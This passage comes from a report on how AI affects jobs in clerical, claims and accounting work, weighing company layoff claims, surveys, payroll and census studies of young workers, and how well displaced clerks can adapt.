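| HSBC, UK wealth division | 70% of advisers and about half of managers and specialists, according to Bloomberg | Probably little |

### How much of this is AI?

Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, when banks were only beginning to experiment with language models. BBC's *Barclays bank cut 5,000 jobs in cost-saving drive* reported that most of the people affected worked in back-office support, and that the bank attributed the cuts to fewer layers of management and better technology and automation. Since Barclays cut that many jobs without the new AI, it might well have made many of the 5,000 cuts that came three years later even without it.

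In May 2026 the chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, said that the fundamental impact of AI was coming but that he didn't quite see it yet. By October, according to Norman, he was crediting AI with the "bulk of efficiency gains", while also calling it "the icing on the cake, not the cake". He used "the cake" to mean a long programme of standardising data, replacing old infrastructure and simplifying processes.

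These statements may be compatible. A model can't check a loan file against the customer's record if the bank keeps that record in four systems that disagree. Once the bank has merged the systems, the model can do the check, but in many cases so could a much simpler program. If both steps are necessary, it makes little sense to divide the lost jobs between them. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI. Sharon Graham, the head of the trade union Unite, went further and accused the bank of using the technology as an "excuse".

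Companies may overstate AI's role in layoffs. SIEPR's economists suggest that some of the layoffs attributed to AI correct over-hiring after the pandemic, and that others free up cash to invest in AI.

Job cuts made to pay for AI are hard to classify. Suppose an insurer dismisses 200 clerks to afford £10 million a year of spending on AI that can't yet do any of their work. The remaining clerks work harder, and some claims take longer. AI has displaced 200 jobs, since the insurer would otherwise have kept those clerks, but it hasn't yet taken over any tasks.

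Research by the advisory firm Gartner found that about 80 percent of organisations that had piloted or deployed what it calls autonomous business capabilities had cut staff. Firms with strong returns had cut jobs at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative returns, according to Snape. If the cuts mostly followed from software that worked, the successful firms should have cut more often. However, the comparison covers how many firms cut jobs, not how many jobs each one cut, so a successful firm could still have removed many more.

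Companies also have reasons to play AI down. Allianz, which ranked second in the 2025 Evident AI Index comparing companies' use of AI, cut 650 jobs in its UK general insurance business in June 2025. It declined to link the cuts to automation and pointed to "market pressures" instead. For months it also attributed the cuts at Allianz Partners to "technological change" and "manual processes". Kunzmann spoke plainly about them only after the talks with the works councils. An employer in the middle of such talks may not want to tell staff or customers that software is replacing employees.

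AI's role is hardest to see in a hiring freeze, because the company has nothing to announce. SIEPR cites human resources executives who say that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. In April 2026, Vim Maru, the head of Barclays UK, compared AI with cash machines, saying that banks redeployed staff after introducing the machines instead of making them redundant. Ingham (2026), in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*, describes him as cautious about what AI would do to the workforce. Even if his history is right, redeployment protects current employees but not people the bank would otherwise have hired.

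The two biases have opposite effects, so the total of AI-attributed cuts could be too high or too low. For a single company, the most useful evidence would be the date the software went live and each department's headcount and number of cases handled before and after that date. If an office handles the same number of claims with fewer people from the month the software arrived, and its backlog and error rate don't grow, the software is a plausible cause of the cuts. If the cuts came first and the backlog grew, cost-cutting is the better explanation.

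### What finance chiefs report

Economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond surveyed 750 finance chiefs for a working paper that HR Dive summarises. Finance chiefs have less reason to impress investors in a survey like this. They saw no meaningful effect of AI on employment at their companies in 2025 and expected no large effect in 2026. Cutting costs was among their least important reasons for investing in AI.

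They did expect routine clerical work to shrink by 2 percentage points by 2028, while technical roles such as engineers and analysts would grow. The size of the clerical decline depends on what the 2 points refer to. If, for example, clerical staff fall from 10 to 8 percent of a company's workforce and total headcount stays the same, a fifth of the clerical jobs disappear. If the number of clerks falls by 2 percent, one job in 50 does. HR Dive's summary mentions both a falling number and percentage points, so the larger decline is possible but not certain.

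The finance chiefs estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent on average in 2025 and would raise it by 3 percent in 2026. Such gains are too small to force layoffs. A bank with 10,000 employees that becomes 3 percent more productive can do the same work with about 290 fewer people, which is probably fewer than resign or retire in a normal year.

The economists also calculated productivity gains from the changes in revenue and employment that the finance chiefs attributed to AI. These gains were smaller than the direct estimates, and only about 0.8 percent in finance. They attribute the gap mostly to delay, since better work may take time to bring in revenue. Some of the gap may also come from finance chiefs' optimism about a tool their company has already paid for.

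Other surveys also find little change so far. SIEPR reports that only 5 percent of firms in US Census data report any effect of AI on employment, with as many gains as losses. That share may count a bakery and a bank equally, so it can hide large differences between firms. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80 percent of executives said their AI investments hadn't yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

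Companies have also been poor at predicting their own cuts. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their headcount over the following year. A year later, Mawson reports, only 14 percent said that it had. In the 2026 survey, 39 percent expected cuts over the next year. If the same proportion of these predictions came true, about 17 percent would report cuts in 2027. The share could be higher because AI systems have improved quickly since the 2025 survey, and companies that needed a year to install software may now be ready to cut.

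### What the Challenger count measures

News stories about AI and layoffs often quote a monthly count of the job cuts employers announce, sorted by the reason given. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. From January to September 2026, the firm counted 573,195 cuts. Employers gave AI as the reason for 120,136 of them, or 21 percent, more than for any other reason.

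AI accounted for 3,961 of 43,281 job cuts in September, or 9 percent, compared with about 22 percent from January to August. A few large announcements can change a month's total, so one month is a poor guide to a trend.

The count measures announced plans, which may take years and may never be fully carried out. Acrisure's 2,250 cuts would all be counted in May 2026, although the company will make them through 2027. The count also relies on employers' explanations, so it has the problems just described. If a company announces 5,000 cuts and cites AI as one of several causes without saying how many are due to it, any single label for all 5,000 will be wrong.

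The count can also miss jobs that AI did remove. It leaves out hiring freezes and retirees who aren't replaced, and a small insurer may never announce that it let three clerks go. The AI total covers every industry, so it can't show how many of the jobs were clerical or in finance.

Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job losses in technology companies, is more open about how broad the label is. Its AI tracker lists 93,217 people laid off in 116 events. It includes jobs that companies cut to fund investment in AI, jobs that AI replaced, and jobs lost because AI disrupted the company's market. AI took over the employee's tasks only in the second category, so the total overstates the number of people replaced by software, perhaps by a lot.

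### Cuts that companies took back

A company that cuts staff too early may have to hire again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 call-centre job cuts in August 2025, after it had introduced an AI voice system to answer customers. The finance workers' union had challenged the cuts, and the bank admitted it had misjudged the need for the jobs and apologised to the staff.

Forty-five jobs is few for a large bank, and these staff answered phones rather than processing documents. The case is still a useful warning for claims and loan offices, where the harm from cutting jobs too early would appear more slowly. Callers who can't get through complain the same day, but a loan file with an unchecked payslip may look fine until the borrower stops paying. By then, the clerk who would have checked it may have left a year earlier.

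## Do payroll and government records show jobs being lost?

Payroll records count everyone an employer pays, so they reflect the hiring freezes and unreplaced retirements that company announcements leave out. In the United States, they show no general loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they do show a shortfall of workers in their early twenties in those occupations, which was still growing in June 2026. Economists disagree about how much of the shortfall AI caused. The records reveal less about accountants, clerks and claims staff, because most researchers group them with programmers and customer service agents.

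### Young workers in US payrolls

ADP runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of its client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and tracked employment in each group by age.

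Researchers found no widespread job losses at the firms they studied. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at those firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure is that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 is 19 percent less than 110). Only about half of that gap is a fall in the number of jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

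Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent, much like employment elsewhere.

On the same measure, the gap for young workers was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in a year. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and then 16 percent, but those came from a different calculation that adjusted for events at each firm, so comparing them with the latest 19 percent would exaggerate the trend. In a summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the researchers write that they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

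Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If firms were dismissing young staff because of AI, the rate should have risen in the exposed jobs.

A hiring slowdown quickly reduces the number of young workers but has little effect on total headcount. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 employees, of whom 80 are aged 22 to 25. Each year about 20 of them turn 26, and the insurer hires 20 new graduates. If it starts hiring 15 a year instead and nobody leaves, after four years it will have 60 young workers, 25 percent fewer than if it had kept hiring 20, and its total headcount will be about 2 percent lower.

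Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's published data on Claude conversations to study how people use AI in each occupation. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, by about 10 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of this kind of use. The link weakens steadily with age and disappears for workers over 40. There was no such slowdown where people mostly work on tasks together with the model, and employment of older workers grew slightly faster.

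Base pay has hardly moved in response. The payroll data leave out bonuses, though, which can be a large part of pay in finance.

### Reasons to doubt the 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and warn against reading them as the effect of AI. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and three of the researchers' own checks make the headline figure less certain.

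Office jobs boomed during the pandemic while many manual jobs disappeared. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, returning relative employment to its old level in late 2022. Relative employment then fell about 17 more points over more than three years, which the end of the boom doesn't explain. But the decline began before ChatGPT existed, and whatever started it may have continued after ChatGPT arrived.

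Education matters more, because occupations with many college graduates have done badly since 2022 even where their AI exposure is low. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was half as large, at 9 points instead of 18. In a larger set of firms, with data starting only in 2021, the same comparison reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

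Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, the larger number is more accurate. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, and employers noticed, the smaller number is closer to the truth.

The sample may also be unusual. It includes only firms that stayed in business and stayed with ADP throughout, and very few have under ten employees. Employment at these firms grew twice as fast as total US employment. A graduate who takes a job at a new, small firm doesn't appear in the data.

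The researchers therefore compared their results with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 points in the survey, too small to be a clear gap. The Bureau changed the survey's weights in 2024, which may explain some of the difference between the two sources, since the raw responses give a gap of about 5 points. The payroll figure is still probably too high for the economy as a whole, but the two sources agree closely for the group of industries that includes finance.

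Testing other explanations weakened the result less. Leaving out computer occupations had almost no effect, and leaving out technology firms reduced the gap only slightly, so programmers alone don't explain the result.

### Hiring in government records

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau records that match employers to their workers and cover far more employers than any single payroll company serves. The records include each worker's industry but not occupation, so Tucker compared industries within each state. In the fifth of state-industry combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Greater exposure was associated with fewer young hires in most sectors.

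The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, which *You're (not) Hired* attributes to a smaller base of employees. The rate is hires divided by employees, so it can recover even if hiring stays low. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers, 40 of whom leave each year, and hires 40 to replace them. Its hiring rate is 40 percent. If it cuts hiring to 30 a year and 40 percent of its young workers still leave each year, the group shrinks until it reaches 75, when only 30 leave each year. The hiring rate is then 40 percent again (30/75), but the firm hires ten fewer young people a year than it did before.

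Tucker also found some signs that young workers' employment, hiring and departures had shifted around the start of the pandemic, as in the payroll data. But when ChatGPT came out, replacement hires and new positions for young workers both fell abruptly relative to those for older workers in the same industries.

Employers across the labour market have been keeping their staff and hiring few new people, which hurts newcomers. The economists Rodgers and Kassens call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. CIO Dive reports that they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. In their account, AI raises the skills needed for a first job, so a graduate may lose out to a more skilled applicant even if no software takes over the work.

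There is also a little evidence of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that suggests college-educated workers in exposed jobs have lost them at a higher rate.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer juniors?

An occupation has the same exposure score at every employer, whether or not the employer has bought any AI. Two teams studied employers that had adopted AI and reached conflicting conclusions.

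Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 firms that had done so by March 2025 accounted for under 4 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of the jobs, because adopters tend to be large.

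Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell about 9 percent at the adopters relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to. At the adopters, the number of junior jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI fell about 7 percent relative to junior jobs in less exposed occupations.

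The cause was again slower hiring. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms than before, but hiring fell by much more. After 2023, tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' adverts for junior jobs, with no similar change in adverts for senior jobs. This is unusually direct evidence of task displacement, because adverts describe the work firms want people to do.

The fall began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. They can't test this, and they point out that some of the lost jobs may come back if firms expected too much of AI.

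The method compares junior and senior staff within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm can't explain the result. But a change that affected only juniors could, such as a firm moving its entry-level office work abroad in the same year it advertised for an AI specialist. The measure of AI adoption also misses firms whose staff use AI without a formal project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

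*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no such effect in Denmark. The researchers and Denmark's statistics office surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, financial advisers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to monthly tax records of earnings and hours. Denmark resembles the United States in that workers use AI about as much and employers can hire and fire about as easily.

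Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar people who didn't use chatbots, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT came out. This is presumably because more capable or better-paid people were quicker to try it. By comparing changes over time, the researchers could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. This held even for people who used a chatbot every day or who said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

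Young people's employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, but it changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged them, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career workers there. Adoption could therefore explain an overall fall of at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points. At least three-quarters of the decline must have another cause, unless employers cut hiring because of AI whether or not they used it.

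### Higher pay and steady unemployment

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) reported the most optimistic result in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They used the US government's monthly household survey up to August 2025 and counted an occupation as exposed if people use Claude for an above-median share of its tasks.

A simple difference-in-differences comparison doesn't work for unemployment because it was already following different trends in more and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT. The team instead compared each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose past trend matched its own. By this method, exposure raised earnings by $89 a week in 2010 prices and left unemployment unchanged.

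Average pay can rise while hiring falls, because hiring fewer low-paid beginners raises the average by itself. This may have happened with bookkeepers. The household survey records an unemployed person's occupation from their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in the unemployment rate for accountants or any other occupation.

In April 2024 the survey also stopped capping very high earnings at $2,884 a week and began replacing them with the average for the top 3 percent of earners. Exposed occupations have more high earners, so this change could account for part of the gain. For example, if 1 in 20 workers in an occupation earned more than the old cap and their recorded pay rose by $1,500, the occupation's average would rise by $75 even if nobody's actual pay changed. The payroll data, which don't have this problem, show little difference in pay between exposed and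 other jobs.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data end | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, ages 22–25 | 19% gap |
| Tucker | Mid-2025 | More and less exposed industries in each state, ages 22–24 | 12% fall in the most exposed |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Early 2025 | Juniors at firms that advertised for AI specialists and at other firms | 9% fall after six quarters |
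| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Danish workers and workplaces that did and didn't take up chatbots | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
| Chen and colleagues | August 2025 | Occupations above and below median exposure | $89 a week more, unemployment unchanged |

Timing explains part of why the Danish results look so different. In the payroll data, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in 2024 and about 20 by mid-2026, so a study that ended in 2024 would have captured roughly two-thirds of it. AI systems that can carry out a whole chain of document steps also arrived mostly after the Danish data ended. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found a clear fall by mid-2024, so timing can't be the main reason for the difference.

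The Danish study is precise enough to have shown a 9 percent fall in early-career jobs if there had been one. Early-career workers made up about 8 percent of employment in the occupations it covers, so a third of a percentage point of employment is about 4 percent of their jobs.

The two teams defined adoption very differently. An employer who encourages staff to use ChatGPT has made a much smaller change than one who hires a specialist to rebuild its processes. The Danish researchers looked separately at workplaces that combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training, and still found no effect, but even that is much less automation than software that handles invoices by itself. Firms that hire a specialist may also have more junior work to automate than other firms.

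Comparisons between occupations and comparisons between employers also measure different things. For example, two insurers might both cancel their trainee intake because they expect AI to do the trainees' work within a few years, even though only one has bought AI software. A study comparing the two insurers would find no effect, while a study comparing insurance trainees with nursing assistants would find a large one. Both studies would find the same results if the insurers had cancelled the intake because business was slow. The Danish findings, together with the fall in young people's jobs across exposed occupations, are therefore consistent with either widespread anticipation of AI or a cause unrelated to AI.

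Remote work is one possible cause, because firms may find it harder to train beginners when experienced colleagues work from home. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler which found that remote work accounts for the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to different data, from payrolls, and found that AI exposure predicted the fall and that remote work did not improve the prediction. Nobody has worked out which data are more reliable on this point.

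Higher interest rates are the other main possible explanation for the relative fall in young people's employment. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms that borrow or plan for growth tend to cut hiring first. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the fall, or about 3 of the 12 points. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at firms adopting AI responds more to interest rates than other workers' employment does.

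Adjusting the payroll data for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap at 18 points. But the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly picks up industries that make or build things, such as construction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues admit that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The effect on lending was large because far fewer homeowners refinance when rates go up, so mortgage lenders needed fewer loan officers and processors for reasons unrelated to software.

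Studies of total employment will mostly miss any job losses among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the payroll data in November 2022. If their jobs fell by 11 percent and nothing else changed, total employment would fall by 0.8 percent, a change that other influences on employment could easily hide. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Yale Budget Lab found little relationship between exposure to AI and employment in the household survey, and another team found that more exposed sectors had gained jobs.

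### Accountants, clerks and claims staff

Most document work falls within the fifth of occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues class as most exposed to AI. The largest occupations in that fifth include accountants, bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks, general office clerks, tellers, loan officers, claims clerks and claims adjusters, but also software developers, customer service representatives and chief executives. The whole group makes up 38 percent of employment in the payroll sample. The researchers single out young software developers and customer service staff as having lost many jobs, but none of the document occupations. The 19 percent is therefore an average that could be too high or too low for a claims office.

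A breakdown by sector gets somewhat closer. It puts finance together with professional services, which include accounting firms, and with information companies. The figures are for workers aged 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2024:

| Professional, information and financial firms | Payroll data | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −6% | −8% |
| Least exposed fifth | +17% | +13% |
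| Gap | 23 points | 21 points |

The two sources agree, so the result is unlikely to come from ADP's unusual mix of firms. But most of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed jobs. In a bank or an accounting firm, these include cleaning and moving stock, which are a poor comparison for a trainee accountant's job. The 6 to 8 percent fall in exposed jobs is more useful, although it still includes young programmers and lawyers' assistants. The survey's margin of error runs from a 4 percent fall to a 12 percent fall.

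The researchers also looked separately at jobs that people can't easily do from home. The exposed jobs in that group include tellers, file clerks, and bookkeeping and auditing clerks. Young workers in the more exposed jobs still did worse than those in the less exposed ones, so remote work can't be the only reason for clerks' losses, and moving jobs abroad probably isn't either.

The other check covers occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, which probably include tellers and some clerks. In these occupations, the gap between exposed and other jobs extends up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. This fits the earlier theory about expertise, in which a clerk has little else to offer once software has learned their main skill. The reassuring average for experienced workers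 could therefore hide some losses among clerks in their late twenties.

Accounting and auditing are among the occupations whose tasks Claude's users most often hand over entirely. Occupations with more of this kind of use tend to have fewer young workers. But the people handing over accounting tasks may not be accountants, and the link is an average across all occupations, so it may not hold for accounting.

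The Danish study found no significant effect on earnings, total hours or early-career jobs for accountants, financial advisers or office clerks. But with roughly 2,300 respondents per occupation, its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss. Humlum and Vestergaard name software development, customer support, law and marketing as the occupations that lost young workers.

The Danish study did find one change among clerks. Chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have recently moved into a new occupation, and the effect was strongest for IT support and, to a lesser extent, office clerks. Newcomers to office work may use a chatbot to make up for what they don't yet know. There was no such effect for accountants, whose job requires years of education, or for financial advisers, who work within their employer's own systems. Across all occupations, the earnings of people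 who switched grew about 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. AI may have helped some people in Denmark into clerical jobs while US firms were hiring fewer beginners.

None of these studies measures the use of extraction software, the technology that matters most for document work. If an insurer buys a system that reads claims and fills in the fields, a Danish clerk asked about chatbots might reasonably answer that she doesn't use one. The résumé study would count the insurer only if it advertised for its own specialist, which it might not do if the vendor installs the system. The payroll, census and household studies assign every insurer's clerks the same exposure, whether or not their employer bought the system. A precise estimate of zero effect from chatbots is therefore compatible with extraction software having a large effect or none.

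Official counts of workers are too coarse to show whether these jobs are being lost. The monthly household survey reaches between 30 and 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, and its estimates for such groups often change by 20 percent or more from one month to the next. Claims clerks are a much smaller occupation, so the survey probably reaches even fewer of them. The yearly occupation counts are larger and steadier, but they don't separate beginners from everyone else.

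Government job counts could easily miss a real loss. As a rough calculation, suppose that 8 percent of the 239,100 US claims clerks would normally be aged 22 to 25, and that the full 19 percent gap applied to them. About 3,600 jobs would be missing, or 1.5 percent of the occupation. That is nearly as much as the 1.9 percent decline that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for claims clerks over ten years, but it is much smaller than the 9 percent by which the Bureau's count of claims adjusters, a similar occupation, changed in just two years.

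## Who bears the losses, and where do they go next?

Clerks who process documents in US offices are mostly women and earn well below the average wage. Many are in their forties and fifties, so the 19 percent shortfall of workers in their early twenties reflects only part of clerks' potential losses. Researchers have a fair idea of which clerks would struggle to change jobs but know much less about what happened to those who already had to.

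### Who does the work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that office and administrative support, the category that covers most clerks, employed 15.1 percent of working women and 5.6 percent of working men in 2025, or about 11.6 million women and 4.8 million men. Older women are the most likely to hold these jobs. More than one in six working women aged 55 to 64 has one, compared with one in 21 working men of the same age.

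The clerks who handle financial documents fit this pattern. The 2024 figures below come from Data USA's *Insurance claims & policy processing clerks*, *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* and *Billing & posting clerks*, and its profile of data entry keyers.

| Occupation | Women | Average age | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 74% | about 42 | $38,531 |
| Billing and posting clerks | 87% | 45 | $46,399 |
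| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 87% | 49 | $48,770 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 81% | 43 | $51,031 |
| All US workers | 47% | | $69,878 |

In each of the three clerk occupations, women earn 15 to 23 percent less than men, though differences in hours and seniority may explain some of the gap.

Few of these jobs require a degree. About 28 percent of data entry keyers stopped at high school, 31 percent have some college, and 21 percent have a bachelor's degree. Pennathur, Boksa and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of Office and Administrative Support Occupations* that office workers also get little training on the job, which makes it harder for them to move to other work if they lose their jobs.

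Insurers employ more data entry keyers than any other industry. The largest numbers live around Salt Lake City and St Louis, so if an insurer closed a processing centre there, many people with the same skills could be looking for work in the same area at once. The number of keyers nationwide fell by 23 percent between 2014 and 2024, and language models became available only near the end of that period.

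According to Bureau of Labor Statistics data, accountants, underwriters and claims adjusters have median ages of 43 to 45, compared with 42 for all workers. Fewer than 2 percent of adjusters and about 5 percent of accountants and auditors are under 25, compared with 12 percent of all workers. Adjusting is rarely a first job, so a freeze on hiring adjusters would mostly hurt people in their late twenties and career changers.

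### Who could find another job?

Exposure scores leave out what happens to someone who loses a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could get through a change of job, for 356 US occupations. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a shorter account in January 2026 (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). The index has four parts:

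- Savings, measured as the median worker's wealth without homes, businesses or vehicles, minus unsecured debt.
- Transferable skills, or how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that have many jobs or are growing.
- The local job market, measured by how many workers there are per square mile where people in the occupation live.
- Age, measured as the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

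Manning and Aguirre express each of the four parts as a distance from the average in standard deviations, take the mean, and convert it to a percentile. Suppose an occupation is 0.6 below average on savings, 0.4 below on skills, exactly average on location and 0.8 below on age. Its mean is −0.45. If 20 percent of US workers are in occupations with a lower mean, the occupation scores 0.20.

Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to be better able to adapt to losing a job (the correlation is 0.50), because many of them are lawyers, managers or software developers with savings and varied skills. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86 percent of them are women.

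Most of those 6.1 million are clerical workers, but the group excludes most clerks who specialise in financial documents. General office clerks and secretaries make up over four-fifths of it. Payroll clerks are included, with a score of 0.15, but bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks and data entry keyers are not. The group also excludes all 229,000 insurance claims and policy clerks, whose score of 0.30 is just above the cut-off. That score still means that about 70 percent of US workers are better placed than claims and policy clerks.

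The group also includes 831,000 medical secretaries and administrative assistants. Their employment should grow by 4 percent by 2034, according to official projections reported by Fortune (2026). A low score means that losing the job would be hard on workers, but it doesn't indicate how likely they are to lose it.

The index gives everyone in an occupation the same score. A 30-year-old claims clerk in Chicago with a year's pay in savings gets the same 0.30 as a 60-year-old in a small town with no savings. The index also leaves out union membership, income, and harms of job loss other than lost pay, such as losing work that gave someone's life meaning.

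For clerks, a bigger problem is that the evidence behind the index comes mostly from isolated layoffs, in which one employer cut jobs while similar jobs survived elsewhere. If AI reduces payroll, billing and claims work at the same time, skills that transfer among the three won't help them much. The index adjusts for this only slightly, by multiplying the size of each possible destination occupation by one plus its projected growth. An occupation projected to lose 6 percent of its jobs therefore still counts at 94 percent of its size.

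Workers' control over their own jobs may also protect them from displacement. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of these measures, argues that scores that ignore what workers want automated will overpredict displacement where workers decide how their work gets done. Claims clerks probably have less control than lawyers over how they work, so this protection may be weakest in clerical jobs.

### What happens to clerks who lose their jobs?

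Unemployment among office workers is still fairly low. Fortune reports a rate of 4 percent in June 2026 for office and administrative support, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier but below the rate for all workers. That rise is roughly 70,000 people in a labour force of about 17 million. In 2025, the rate was 2.4 percent for adjusters and 2.0 percent for accountants and auditors, compared with 4.3 percent for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

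But it is hard to tell from these rates where displaced clerks go. A bookkeeper who loses her job and goes to work in a shop counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work is not counted.

Studies that follow people for ten years after a layoff necessarily predate language models. Those that Manning and Aguirre review cover displaced workers in general, so they are only a rough guide to clerks:

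| Question | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Do older people find work again? | Workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to do so than those aged 35 to 44 (Farber, US) |
| How much do older people lose? | More than twice the earnings losses of younger workers (Couch and Placzek) |
| Does the next job matter? | People who moved to more skilled work caught up with their expected earnings within seven years; those who moved to less skilled work never did (Neffke and colleagues) |
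| Do transferable skills help? | Ten percentage points more transferability went with losses 1 to 4 percent smaller (Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston) |
| Does education help? | Graduates lost 20 percent of their wages and high school dropouts 3 percent in one study (Braga), but a Swedish study found smaller losses for the more educated (Athey and colleagues) |

Age is probably the biggest disadvantage for displaced bookkeeping clerks, whose average age is 49, but the job they move to may matter as much. One obvious option is receptionist, a job with median US pay of $37,230 in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles* (2026). That is about a quarter less than the average bookkeeping clerk earns, although this compares a median with an average. Receptionists are also in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, so the clerk might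 have to change jobs again.

Evidence from earlier office automation doesn't settle where displaced workers go next. Researchers studied the loss of 180 jobs in Cabot Bank's exceptions department using the bank's own records, which included the pay of workers who stayed but not the later careers of those who left.

Retraining seems to help at least some people. Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study of displaced workers who went through US federal job-training programmes, including people who moved into or out of jobs with high AI exposure. Their earnings rose after training, but earnings usually recover somewhat after a layoff anyway, so training accounts for only part of the rise.

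### Moving into office work with AI

In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have recently changed occupation, in some cases to become office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard found that by December 2024, users had gained hours in their newest occupation equal to about 4 percent of a full-time job, relative to non-users. An extra 4 in every 100 users switching would produce roughly the same gain. A more cautious estimate, which allows for trends that predate chatbots, is 1.3 percent for all users and 4.1 percent for daily users.

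The survey could detect moves into the 11 occupations but not out of them, because everyone invited was working in one in June 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for people who had been pushed out by using tax records to track staff who were at each workplace before ChatGPT was released, including those who later left. Staff at workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't lose hours or change occupation more than staff elsewhere.

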